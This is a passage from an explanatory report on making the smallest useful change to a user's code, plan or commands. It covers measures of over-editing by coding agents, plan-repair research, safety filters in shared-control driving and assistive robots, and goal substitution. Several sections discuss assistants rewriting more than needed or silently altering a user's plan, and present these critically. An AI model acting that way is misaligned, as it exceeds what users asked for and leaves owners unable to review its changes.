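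Excess edit distance is only useful if it agrees with people's judgments. Three developers compared pairs of repairs for Zhu and colleagues without seeing the models' names or the scores. They judged which repair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original program. Excess edit distance matched their majority 94.8% of the time on ease of review and in 96.9% of decided cases on faithfulness. The developers were unanimous on 77 of the 100 pairs for ease of review and 89 for faithfulness. A different measure, the amount of extra branching and nesting that a repair adds, matched them in only 72.7% and 69.2% of cases, respectively.

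The study was small, with three developers judging short functions, and all three were volunteers whom the researchers knew personally. But the agreement is high enough that excess edit distance probably captures what a reviewer means by a small change. The study doesn't show that the smaller repair is safer, because both repairs in every pair passed the tests and the researchers didn't ask which would hold up better later.

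A repair can also have a high excess distance without containing unnecessary edits. One annotator reviewed 100 working repairs with high excess distances and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives to the known fix, and 4 were unclear.

A less suitable measure can reverse a comparison. CodeBLEU, a popular measure of the similarity of two programs, gives higher scores to programs that share long stretches of text. In two cases that Zhu and colleagues examined, o4-mini fixed the bugs with a small patch but renamed some nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. CodeBLEU scored the rewrites as the smaller edits because the renamed variables broke up more of the matching text. But the ranking stayed the same when Zhu and colleagues counted changed lines or changes to the program's syntax tree instead of tokens.

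Changes to a plan written in ordinary language are harder to measure. Changing "delete the table after the check" to "before the check" replaces one word but ruins the plan, and rewording every step might change nothing that matters. An assistant measuring the size of a change should probably compare the steps and their order first, and count words only to estimate how much the owner has to reread.

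### Which changes the repair needs

Real faults seldom come with a known fix. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, use a measure that doesn't require one. They split a working patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undo one block at a time, and rerun the tests. If the tests now fail, the patch needed that block. The *necessity precision* of the patch is:

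necessity precision = needed blocks / all changed blocks

In the paper's worked example, a function that reads dates crashes on empty text when it should return nothing. The patch has four blocks: a check on the input's type, the fix itself, a renamed variable and a line that logs debugging information. Only undoing the fix makes the test fail, so the necessity precision is 1/4.

The result depends heavily on the tests. Judged by the tests alone, 33% of the code blocks in human developers' own patches were unneeded, which seems far too high. Goel and colleagues then had a language model write small scripts to compare the program's behaviour with and without each of these blocks. They reclassified a block as needed if it changed behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch, which cut the share of unneeded developer blocks to 3%. Coding agents scored 2.3 percentage points better than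 developers under the tests alone, but 4.5 points worse under this stricter check. The check favours developers, though, because it uses their patches as the standard for what is needed. When Goel and colleagues counted any block that changed behaviour as needed, the agents were ahead by 0.8 points.

Necessity precision seems to capture something that size misses. Goel and colleagues identified which of the agents' blocks lay outside every function the developer had touched, a rough sign that the developer wouldn't have written them. If one such block were paired with one other block, the "unneeded" label would distinguish them about 72% of the time, counting ties as half, while block size would do no better than chance. No human reviewers have checked the labels yet.

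A patch scores the maximum of 1 when removing any single block would break something. Goel and colleagues call such a patch *1-minimal*, a term from delta debugging, which is a method for cutting a failing input down to the part that causes the failure. A 1-minimal patch may not be the smallest one. Suppose the assistant moves D to the end and also adds two steps that close the shop before the migration and reopen it afterwards. If the owner removes only the closing step, the script stops with an error because there is nothing to reopen. If the owner removes only the reopening step, the shop stays closed. But if the shop was going to be closed that night anyway, the owner could remove both steps and have a smaller patch that still works.

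The live replication plan could also score 1 while replacing nearly everything the owner wrote, because every step may be necessary for replication to work. Undoing blocks can only shrink the repair that the assistant chose, and the smallest repair may be a completely different one. A patch also scores 1 if an agent rewrites 60 neighbouring lines to fix one of them, because all 60 form a single needed block. Excess edit distance would be high for that rewrite, so the two measures work better together.

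Finding the smallest possible patch quickly becomes impractical as the number of blocks grows. A patch is 1-minimal if removing any single block makes a test fail, so checking a 20-block patch takes 20 test runs. Trying every combination of those blocks takes more than a million runs and still misses any repair that the agent never wrote.

### Repairing a plan or planning afresh

Researchers in automated planning have studied how to find small repairs since well before coding agents existed. A planner is a program that takes a list of facts that are true at the start, a goal, and a set of actions, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. The assistant could describe the shop's migration this way by giving D the precondition "the copy has passed its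 check". The original plan then fails at its second step, because nothing has made that fact true yet.

At this point the planner can throw the plan away and start again, or try to repair it. Repair could save computing time, and it respects what people have already agreed to, but *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) showed that these two aims can conflict.

They studied *conservative* plan modification, which means keeping as much of the old plan as possible. Stated precisely, the problem is to decide whether some plan solves the new task and also contains at least k steps of the old one. They considered three ways to count the steps that survive:

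- The planner may delete old steps, but may add new ones only before and after the part it keeps.
- The planner may also insert new steps in the middle.
- The planner counts the steps that both plans contain, in any order.

These rules also give different results for the shop's plan. If the planner may add steps only at the ends, moving D to the end keeps four old steps (E, I, C and S) and adds D after them. Moving D to just after the check keeps only E, I and C, because keeping S too would mean inserting D in the middle. The safer order is then the smaller change, whereas counting adjacent swaps made it the larger one. If the planner may also insert steps in the middle, both orders keep four steps, and if order doesn't count, both keep all five.

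Nebel and Koehler's main result is that conservatively modifying a plan can be harder than planning from scratch. In general, both problems are PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves either efficiently in every case. But for one class of planning tasks, a computer can plan efficiently, while conservative modification is NP-complete and so has no known efficient solution. This holds whether the planner may add steps only at the ends or may insert them in the middle. Nebel and Koehler could not find such a case for the rule that ignores order.

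Repair can be harder because a planner that starts from scratch may stop at the first plan that works, while a conservative planner must show that no other working plan keeps more of the old one. The result holds even if the starting facts are identical and the goal differs by a single fact. Nebel and Koehler also proved that finding the largest reusable part of an old plan is PSPACE-hard, so there is probably no quick way to decide what to keep before filling the gaps.

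These are worst cases, and an assistant could check all 120 orders of the owner's plan instantly. But twenty steps have more than two billion billion orders, and a planner would need some structure in the problem to avoid searching through them. Nebel and Koehler concluded that conservative repair makes sense only where abandoning a planned step is itself a drawback. This is often true of a user's plan, because the owner has read it, may have told colleagues when each step will happen, and would have to check a new plan from the beginning.

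Repair often works well in practice. For plans that no longer fit the circumstances, Fox and colleagues compared planning from scratch with adapting the old plan, which they did with a program they built on the planner LPG. Adapting was faster and preserved more of the old plan. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) notes that they called this similarity to the old plan "stability", a term from control theory.

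Neither approach guarantees the smallest possible change. *Optimally stable plan repair* (Saetti and Scala, 2025) shows how to guarantee it under Fox and colleagues' measure. Each step added to or left out of the old plan carries a penalty of 1, and reused steps carry none. The total penalty then equals the set difference, so any planner that finds the plan with the lowest total also finds the closest one. For the shop, both safe orders have a penalty of 0, and adding a backup has a penalty of 1. The planner could return either safe order, and the assistant could choose the one with D at the end without increasing the penalty.

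Saetti and Scala illustrate the method with a robot that has planned seven moves across a grid to reach a key. After the first move, it finds a wall in the way. One new route makes five new moves and then rejoins the old path for the last one. It drops six of the original seven moves, so its distance is 5 + 6 = 11. Another route turns back and goes around, making four new moves and then following the last four of the old plan. It drops only three of the original moves, so its distance is 4 + 3 = 7. Ignoring order does little harm here because each move specifies its starting square, which largely determines when it can happen. Set difference works much worse for the migration because the owner's deletion can run at almost any time.

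They then tested the method on problems from a 2018 planning competition. They took plans that solved these problems and changed the starting conditions by carrying out one, two or five random actions. With a basic search method and 30 minutes per problem, repair solved 193 of 318 problems and planning from scratch solved 181. With a stronger planner, Delfi1, repair solved 222 and planning from scratch solved 243.

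The results also depended on how far the situation had moved from the one the plan was made for. With the basic search method, repair solved 75 problems against 60 after one random action, but 53 against 59 after five. Saetti and Scala suspect that the planner wastes effort trying to reuse steps that are no longer relevant. Similarly, when most of a user's plan rests on a false belief, an assistant may find it easier to start again than to look for the smallest edit.

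Where both approaches found a plan, repair usually stayed much closer to the original. With Delfi1, the average distance fell from 28.5 to 5.2 in problems based on the board game Agricola, and from 37.5 to 10.4 in problems based on the card game Spider. Repair no longer guarantees the smallest change when the planner accepts the first reasonable plan it finds. In Termes, where robots build towers and the original plans are very long, the average distance was 1,028 for repair with one such planner and 683 for planning afresh.

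### When the smallest edit leaves a bad plan

The robot's route closest to the old plan takes eight moves, while the route that drops more of that plan takes six. Keeping the original steps can therefore make the result worse. The main objection to choosing the smallest edit is that it preserves any flaws in the plan's structure.

The owner's plan also has a structural weakness. If the shop stays open, it loses the orders that arrive after the export, however the five steps are arranged. To prevent this, the assistant would have to add a shop closure during the move or replication to the plan, and a search that only rearranges steps can't find either.

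Small edits can also add up. Suppose the owner has a dozen tables to move. Reordering the steps takes 2 units of effort once, but someone has to spend another 3 units on each table to recover the orders that came in during the copy. Setting up replication takes 20 units once and avoids the manual work. The small edit takes less effort for up to five tables, the two are equal at six, and replication takes less for seven or more. An assistant that considers one table at a time would recommend the small edit for all twelve.

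Someone who prefers small edits can answer that nothing forces the assistant to minimise distance alone. It can add the costs that come later:

total cost = size of the edit + expected cost of later failures and repairs

Suppose each place D moves carries a penalty of 1 point and an outage after a failed switch-over carries a penalty of 20. Moving D to the end adds one point more than moving it to just after the check, so the longer move is worth making if the switch-over has more than a 5% chance of failing. That threshold is probably too high, because the owner can read D in fifth place as easily as in fourth.

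The weights in such a sum need care. To train models to make smaller edits, Zhu and colleagues gave each working repair a reward of 0.1 minus its excess edit distance, and each failed repair a reward of −0.2. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 so scored lower than a failed one. That is reasonable when nearly every bug needs only one or two tokens changed, so such a large rewrite is almost certainly unnecessary. If an assistant used the same reward to correct the owner's plan, it could choose a small edit that loses orders rather than a large one that saves them.

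The opposite mistake, rewriting too much as a precaution, is easier to miss. Nobody can check in advance how much damage later failures would do, so an assistant that relies on its own estimate can justify almost any rewrite. It would be better to include the safety margin in the requirements for an acceptable plan, where the owner can see it, and then look for the smallest edit that meets them. For example, the assistant might require that the old table be kept until the application has switched over successfully. Of the 120 orders, only E, I, C, S, D meets this condition and the earlier ones, so the smallest edit now puts D at the end. If the application must first run on the new server for a day, the plan also needs a waiting step before D. The owner can then decide whether the extra safety is worth paying for two servers for another day.

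## Adjusting a person's actions in shared control

Unlike the shop owner, who can think about an edited plan overnight, a driver who brakes too late for a corner has no time to read anything, so a machine that shares control of the car must make the smallest edit itself, many times a second. Each correction is a takeover because nobody approves it, but most change very little. Engineers had to turn "the smallest change that makes this safe" into a problem that a computer can solve within milliseconds. They have tested the resulting systems with volunteers in racing simulators and with people who need a robot arm to eat.

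### How a safety filter changes a command

A safety filter sits between the person's controls and the machine. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes the arrangement for racing cars, where the commands can come from a person or from another program. At each instant, the filter does the following:

1. It reads the person's command, u_h.
2. It predicts where that command would take the machine.
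3. If the predicted path is safe, it passes u_h on unchanged.
4. Otherwise, it sends the safe command u that minimises the squared distance (u − u_h)².

Suppose a person commands a speed of 12 m/s where the safe limit is 9 m/s. Sending 9 m/s gives a squared distance of 9 from the command, and sending 8 m/s gives 16, so the filter sends 9 m/s. If the person commands 8 m/s, the filter sends it unchanged and the distance is zero.

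The filter measures the size of a correction by adding up the squared changes to each of the car's controls. Suppose the car will stay on the track only if the filter changes the steering by 0.3 or the braking by 0.4, on scales from −1 to 1. The squares are 0.09 and 0.16, so the filter changes the steering. If the designer decides that steering matters more to drivers and counts its square twice, the steering correction scores 0.18 and the filter changes the braking instead. Here too, the smallest correction depends on the measure, although the designer chooses the measure once, before anyone drives.

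The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists three things the filter also needs: fresh estimates of the machine's state with known error bounds, corrections that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. Fresh estimates matter because at 12 m/s, a position reading half a second old is already 6 metres out.

Designers can also set the safe limits too tightly. *Online User Assessment for Minimal Intervention During Task-Based Robotic Assistance* (Kalinowska, Fitzsimons and colleagues, 2018) points out that strict obstacle avoidance stops wheelchair users from manoeuvring close to a wall. Even if the filter changes their commands as little as possible, the correction is unnecessary.

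### Mixing two commands

*Blending* is an older and very common alternative. The machine works out its own command, u_m, and sends a weighted average of the two all the time:

u = (1 − λ)u_h + λu_m

Suppose λ is 0.3, the person commands 12 m/s and the machine commands 6. The result is 10.2, which is still above the limit of 9. If the person commands 8, which is safe, the result is 7.4. Blending can therefore leave a dangerous speed above the limit and still change a safe one.

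*Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) used these weights on a legged robot, with a separate safety constraint. The machine's weight was 0.3 and fell to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick. Operators had to do less work, but the user study found no statistically significant gain in safety.

Some systems also raise the weight when their estimate of the person's goal is more certain or when an obstacle is near, according to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025).

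*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes two drawbacks of blending a person's commands with a machine's. First, two good commands can combine into a bad one. If the person steers left around a tree and the machine steers right, averaging the two steers into the tree. Second, a blending system usually has to identify the person's goal before it can help. In an experiment where people used a robot arm to pick up bites of food, such a system helped only 31% of the time, and it took 29.4 seconds on average to identify the goal with enough confidence to start. The paper's own method avoids the wait by making movements that are useful for several goals, such as turning the fork the right way and bringing it closer to all the bites.

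A safety filter doesn't need to know the user's goal. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a safety constraint with and without added assistance for people operating a robot remotely. The constraint alone produced the fewest collisions. In their ratings, some participants favoured no assistance and others favoured assistance combined with the safety constraint. Participants felt less in control when the assistance departed from what they intended.

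### Looking far enough ahead

A filter that checks only the next instant can approve every command on the way to a crash. Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 m/s and can slow down by at most 8 m/s every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If it is still going 20 m/s when it is 20 metres from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent a crash. An action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state where failure is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

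Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*, used a filter that simulated about 10,000 possible commands at a time, each over the next 25 or 30 steps. It discarded the commands that ended in an accident and sent whichever of the rest was closest to the user's. It repeated this 60 to 100 times a second.

Broad and colleagues had twenty people try the filter on a simulated race car and a simulated robot that balances on its wheels. The participants' only task was to keep the car on the road and the robot upright. With the filter, a significantly larger share of runs stayed safe on both machines, and people lasted longer before failing. Most preferred the assistance and didn't find it frustrating. The benefit was larger for the balancing robot, perhaps because people already knew how to handle something like a car.

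The simulation assumed that users would keep giving nearly the same command, so the filter can block a safe manoeuvre when a driver swings wide and means to turn hard a moment later. Some participants also deliberately drove at the edge of safety or tried to make the filter fail when they knew it might help, but were much more cautious without it.

Kalinowska and colleagues had tested a simpler filter a year earlier, which only accepted or rejected each input. Volunteers pushed a simulated cart back and forth to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. If the filter rejected a push, the cart moved as though nobody had pushed it. People who had done well without help tended to have fewer pushes rejected, though the correlation was weak (−0.14). When everyone later worked unassisted, the 18 people who had practised with the filter balanced the pendulum for longer than the 10 who had practised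 without it. Practising with the filter may have helped because people had to find the right push themselves after a rejection.

### Correcting earlier and more gently

A filter that looks far enough ahead can still act early or late. A *last-resort* filter waits until the last moment at which it can still prevent a crash, so it then has to make the largest possible correction. In the example with the wall, it does nothing until the car is 25 metres away and then brakes as hard as possible. Braking from 50 metres would have taken half the force.

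*Control barrier functions* offer a way to start sooner. The designer gives each state a safety margin, h, which is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter then limits how fast the margin may shrink:

h(next) ≥ γ × h(now)

Here γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.7, each step may use at most 30% of the remaining margin, so the margin never reaches zero.

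Take a robot that can stop instantly, 10 metres from a wall, whose operator keeps commanding it to move 4 metres per step. Both filters below send the closest command they allow:

| Step | γ = 0: metres moved | γ = 0.7: metres moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 |

With γ = 0, the robot goes from full speed to a standstill in two steps. With γ = 0.7, it slows down gradually and is still 2.4 metres from the wall after the fourth step. But over the four steps, the gentler filter removes more of the operator's commanded movement, 8.4 metres compared with 6. The operator might also have been about to stop, which would make the early corrections unnecessary.

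### Left or right of an obstacle

The calculation is fast when the safe set is *convex*, meaning that every point between two safe points is also safe. Speeds from 0 to 9 m/s form a convex set, but the positions around a tree don't, because a point between a safe position on the left and one on the right may be inside the trunk.

This can also leave two safe commands tied for nearest. Suppose a person steers straight at the tree, and the car will miss it only if the steering is at least 0.2 to the left or 0.2 to the right. Both corrections have a squared distance of 0.04, so the measure gives no reason to prefer either.

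*Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) handles such cases by including the choice of side in the calculation. A robot is clear of a rectangular obstacle if it is beyond at least one of the four sides. The method gives each side a variable that is either 0, which enforces that side's limit, or 1, which switches the limit off. At least one limit per obstacle must stay on. The computer then searches for the combination of sides and command that changes the user's input least. For each side, the researchers calculate in advance the positions and speeds from which the robot can remain safe indefinitely, so the method rejects commands that would make a later crash unavoidable.

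The test maze had five rectangles, with twenty sides in total. In the worst case, a computer would have to consider more than a million on-off patterns, but the average calculation took 1.81 milliseconds. The controller repeated the calculation 50 times a second and could change sides whenever the user's input made another side the better choice. If the person in the example moves the wheel just 0.05 to the right, passing on the right needs a change of 0.15 and passing on the left needs 0.25, which breaks the tie in favor of the right.

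Chaubey and colleagues had 66 people steer a simulated robot through the maze with and without the controller. Nobody collided with anything while using it. People also finished faster with it, even after the researchers excluded the time lost to collisions in the unassisted runs. Participants rated the assisted robot higher for following their actions accurately, although only the unassisted robot did exactly what they commanded. Perhaps they were judging whether the robot went where they wanted.

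Some of the extra speed came from taking more risks. One participant wrote that with assistance "I tend to choose more aggressive (and shorter) route". People who had used the controller first were slower when they later drove without it, which suggests they had come to rely on it. The study compared the controller only with unassisted driving, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer it to another filter.

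### The Princeton racing study

Lidard and colleagues (2025) compared two filters in *Safety with Agency*. At Princeton University, 83 unpaid volunteers drove a BMW around the Silverstone circuit in a realistic racing simulator, against a slower Mazda. Most had driven a car but had never raced. The researchers divided them into three groups of similar experience: 25 people had no filter, 29 had a last-resort filter, and 29 had a "human-centred" filter based on a control barrier function.

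Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes in their assigned condition, then another five minutes without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told all three groups that they might receive AI assistance, so believing they had help could not by itself explain differences between the groups.

Both filters relied on the same neural network, which had spent more than three weeks learning from simulated driving. It estimated a quantity called Q(x, u). This is the smallest distance to the track edge or the other car that would occur if the driver took action u in state x and the car was then driven as safely as possible. V(x) is the value of Q for the best available action. The last-resort filter did nothing while V was above zero, and then replaced the driver's command completely. The human-centred filter looked for the action closest to the driver's that satisfied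 this condition:

Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7 × V(x)

In practice, Oh and colleagues' filter checked only 2,000 points on the line between the driver's action and the safest one the system knew. They had tried searching every possible action, but errors in the neural network's estimates led to poor safety. The filter was in effect blending the two commands, using the smallest machine weight that passed the safety test. A smaller safe correction could exist away from that line.

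Whenever either filter changed a command, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of the change. The drivers answered questions about each session on five-point scales. The human-centred filter compared with the other two conditions as follows:

| Measure in the middle session | Against no filter | Against the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | significantly less often | no significant difference |
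| Collisions | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Confidence about driving safely | significantly higher | no significant difference |
| Feeling of control | no significant difference | significantly higher |
| Perceived smoothness | no significant difference | significantly higher |
| Overall satisfaction | significantly higher | significantly higher |
| Lap time | no significant difference | no significant difference |

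The human-centred filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter, during 30.3% of the driving time compared with 19.7%. But it changed the drivers' inputs less, by an average of 0.184 compared with 0.305, and the car's recorded movements were smoother. Drivers in the last-resort group felt less in control in the second session than in the first. How often a machine intervenes is therefore a poor guide to how much control people feel they have lost.

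Fighter pilots accept a ground-collision system that also waits until the last moment, but they might never experience an activation. The racing drivers felt the abrupt corrections repeatedly because they reached the edge of safety at corner after corner.

The results support a slightly weaker claim than Oh and colleagues' conclusion that their filter doesn't compromise the feeling of control. The unassisted group gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, and with fewer than 30 people per group, a modest loss could easily have gone undetected. The comparison with the last-resort filter is much stronger, because both filters used the same neural network and kind of arrows and differed mainly in how they intervened.

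The filter probably had no clear effect on collisions because the opponent's movements are hard to predict. Designing it for the possibility that the other car could swerve into the driver at any moment would have made overtaking impossible, so the researchers trained the network without that assumption. As a result, the filter offers a much weaker guarantee against hitting another car than against crossing the track edge, which doesn't move.

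The choice of 0.7 for γ was partly subjective. Oh and colleagues first picked it by trying the filter themselves, then tested ten values with a computer driver. Higher values made the driving smoother but changed the driver's commands more. The value 0.7 had the best combined score, but that score included two measures of smoothness and only one of how much the commands changed. Giving more weight to preserving the driver's commands could favour a lower value.

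The filter groups may also have come to rely on the help. In the final session, when no one had help, the unassisted group's average lap time kept improving, while both filter groups slowed down and ended up slightly behind. The differences were not statistically significant, but they were in the same direction as the slower unassisted runs in Chaubey and colleagues' maze.

Good ratings don't guarantee that people are safer. In the user study for *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), one assistance method had about the same collision rate as direct control, but people rated it much less safe. A developer would have needed both measures to see that the method made people uneasy without making collisions more likely.

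### When disabled users wanted more automation

In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) tested whether people who depend on a robot arm to pick things up want it to do as much as possible. Over three weeks, ten people with spinal cord injuries used the arm. Some controlled it manually, directing each movement and rotation of its gripper. Others clicked on an object on a screen, and the arm fetched it. The automatic mode took much less effort and about the same time, but it didn't make people correspondingly more satisfied.

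*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier conference report on the same project by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, gives the satisfaction scores. On a scale from −3 to 3, manual users averaged 2.19 and automatic users 2.00. With only ten people, that difference could easily be chance. Needing more clicks was strongly correlated with lower satisfaction among automatic users (−0.90), but only weakly among manual users (−0.30). People seemed to forgive their own clumsiness more readily than the machine's. In interviews, participants saw the benefit of automation but also liked being in charge.

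How much help people prefer also depends on how hard the task is. Javdani and colleagues compared blending with their own method, which helps more. People had no clear preference when grasping an object, but they preferred the more helpful method for the harder task of picking up food with a fork.

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues studied robot-assisted feeding with people who need help eating. Ten people with limited mobility came to the laboratory, and eight more watched videos online. In the least automated version, the user chose how the robot picked up a piece of fruit, how it brought the fruit to the mouth, and when. In each of the other versions, the robot made one of those three decisions. The researchers also made the robot fail on purpose in some trials.

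Participants showed no statistically significant preference for more automation. But those with the most severe impairments gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy than those who could move more. One participant, paralysed from the top of the neck down, said, "I didn't like having it do step by step," but still wanted to control the speed. Another participant, who owned a robot arm without automatic features, estimated that eating one piece of fruit with it would take about 45 minutes. The study's trials took about a minute and a half.

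Participants said they could tolerate the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and failing to deliver it properly about 25% of the time. One suggested the robot work automatically until something went wrong, then ask how to proceed. That would save the user effort on ordinary bites and let them decide what to do when the robot's choices had just proved unreliable.

Even the least automated version in that study planned and carried out each movement by itself, so the participants were choosing between different amounts of help, with no unassisted option. Their answers also provide little evidence about how much control people want when they could do the task easily on their own.

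Since preferences vary so much, a designer can let users choose. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) had 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how a robot arm shared control with them, and all 17 settled on an arrangement. An AI assistant could offer a similar setting for how readily it edits a plan. However, users may not know for weeks whether an edit to a plan was good, whereas they can feel within seconds whether a robot arm is helping too much.

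### Why plans are harder to filter

Much of this depends on a mathematical definition of safety. In the racing study, a car was safe if its distances to the track edge and to the other car stayed above zero. Nobody has such a formula for the shop owner's migration. Someone has to decide whether losing one evening's orders makes the plan unsafe or just inconvenient, and the answer may depend on facts that only the owner knows. In *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, d'Oleire Uquillas suggests also using the Princeton approach for surgical robots, drones and household devices, all of which have positions and speeds that a computer can measure.

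Commands to a machine are also easier to adjust than plans. A machine can travel at 8.5 m/s instead of 8 or 9, but there may be no working plan halfway between exporting a table and setting up live replication. An assistant that combines steps from the owner's method with steps from its own could produce a plan worse than either, much as averaging a left turn and a right turn around the tree would steer into it.

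*Human-AI Safety* proposes extending safety filters to conversations with AI. In its example, the assistant predicts that its advice could lead to a microwave accident, so it specifies a microwave-safe bowl. The filter corrects the assistant's advice before giving it, and the person still decides what to do. Even this would require the assistant to predict how someone will act on its advice, which is much harder than predicting how a car will respond to its brakes.

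Whether silent correction is acceptable depends most on time. The Princeton filter ran 30 times a second, so the driver could not approve each change but could see the arrows and respond immediately. If an assistant silently moved the deletion in the owner's migration plan, the owner might not notice until something failed, and the assistant would have had hours to ask.

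## Proposing another goal or correcting a mistaken belief

A safety filter can correct a driver by turning the wheel slightly less, but a small change can't make every request safe. If a robot arm is bound to drop the red bowl, a slightly different movement probably won't prevent this. Similarly, the shop owner wants a new server because the shop is slow, but every version of the migration leaves the slow query in place. In such cases, the assistant can propose a different goal, or correct the belief that made the plan look sensible and let the user choose again.

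### Finding the nearest goal that works

Jeong and colleagues designed a method called SALT (for "safe alternatives") for robots that can't do what someone has asked. It works like a safety filter, but searches among goals instead of movements:

1. The user names a goal, such as picking up the red bowl.
2. A neural network predicts whether the robot can achieve it without failing on the way.
3. If the goal passes, the robot goes ahead.
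4. If it doesn't, the software looks for the most similar goal that does pass, and asks the user whether that would be acceptable.

The network estimates V(s, g) for a robot that starts in state s and pursues goal g. V depends on two margins. The first, l, is zero or below when the robot has achieved the goal. The second, h, is above zero when it has failed, for example by closing its gripper on nothing. Each moment's score is the larger of the current l and the highest h so far, and V is the lowest score during the run. If the robot lifts the bowl (l = −0.1) and h never rises above −0.2, V is −0.1 and the goal passes. If h reaches 0.3 before the lift, every moment scores above zero, so the goal fails.

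V describes what the robot would do with the control software it has. The racing filters checked whether the safest possible driving could still rescue the car, which is an easier test to pass. For an assistant judging a person's plan, SALT's version seems more useful, because a migration that only an expert could complete isn't safe for the shop owner.

The search for an alternative is then:

minimise d(g, g_user; θ) over all goals g, subject to V(s, g) ≤ 0

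Here g_user is the goal the user asked for, d measures how different another goal is from it, and θ is the user's purpose. When the possible goals are three objects on a table, the software can check them all. When the goal could be any point along a wall, it draws about 100 candidates from a bell curve centred on the requested point, discards those that fail the test, and returns the remaining one closest to the request. The curve starts with a variance of 0.1. If every candidate fails, the software doubles the variance to include goals further from the request and tries again. If it still finds nothing, it asks the user for a new goal.

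About 95% of the network's predictions were correct in a simulated navigation task. With a simulated robot arm, about 75% were correct for starting positions near the boundary between success and failure. There, 47% of its predictions of failure were wrong, so nearly half of the alternatives would have been unnecessary. That would be a serious fault in a takeover, but a user who is offered an alternative can still insist on the red bowl if the software allows it.

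### A bowl for soup or a bowl for sorting

The similarity measure has to depend on why the user wants the bowl, but the safety test doesn't. A brown bowl is a good substitute for the red bowl if the user wants it for soup, but the red mug is better if they are sorting the kitchen by colour. Physical distance is a poor measure of similarity in both cases.

Jeong and colleagues compared several measures of similarity. One turned descriptions of the objects into text embeddings, lists of numbers meant to place words with similar meanings close together. Another asked GPT-4o, now an old model, which object was most closely related to the request. A third learned each user's idea of similarity by showing them three objects at a time and asking which two were most alike. In a test with ten kitchen objects and three purposes, this personalised measure found the best substitute in 12 of 15 cases,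 and the other two found it in 9. Both others proposed a white mug in place of a red one when the purpose was sorting by colour. But the test used a simulated user, and the personalised measure used a hand-made list of each object's features, so the comparison favours it.

The researchers also asked 20 expert users from university labs which substitutes they would accept for each of three objects, and compared their answers with SALT's suggestions from 1,000 starting positions per object. With GPT-4o or the personalised measure, the result was acceptable to the users 70 to 100% of the time. This range is somewhat inflated because it includes runs where the robot could safely fetch the original object and had nothing to suggest. Text embeddings did far worse. When the robot couldn't safely fetch the red bowl, they led to an acceptable suggestion only 2% of the time for soup and 10% for sorting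 by colour.

When the request was for the red mug to drink soup from, 35% of the annotators wanted neither of the other objects, so no similarity measure could have satisfied everyone.

The shop owner's purpose matters just as much. If the old server is about to shut down, the nearest alternative to the migration is another way to move the table. If the owner wants a faster shop, the nearest alternative is to fix the query and leave the table where it is. An assistant that compares only the wording of goals would probably suggest another migration in both cases.

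### When the user's goals conflict

A plan often serves several goals, each achievable alone but not together. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, describe a system that works out which goals clash and lets the user decide what to give up. A language model handles the conversation, and a conventional planner does the calculation. The planner looks for two kinds of set:

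- A *minimal unsolvable subset* is a group of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them leaves a group that some plan can achieve.
- A *minimal correction set* is a group of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, with no goal in it that the user could have kept.

In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match both need the evening, so those two goals form the unsolvable subset. There are two minimal correction sets, one containing dinner and the other the match.

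Suppose the shop owner wants to keep the shop open, lose no orders and avoid setting up replication. The owner can have any two of these, but not all three. The options are to close the shop for the night, accept that some orders will go missing, or learn to set up replication. Each option drops one goal, so the assistant can't rank them by counting dropped goals, and only the owner knows what a night's sales are worth.

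### Correcting the smallest part of a belief

In planning research, a *model* is a person's picture of a task, including its starting facts, goal and actions. *Model reconciliation* means finding a small change to the person's model so that their evaluation of a plan matches the machine's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way for robots to explain their plans.

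Their example is a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. The person watching doesn't know this, so the tucking looks like a wasted step. Their model differs from the robot's in three ways:

- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires a crouch.
- Tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

A full explanation would list all three. The *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan optimal in the person's corrected model. Here that set contains only the first fact, because somebody who knows that moving requires a tucked arm can see why the robot tucks it.

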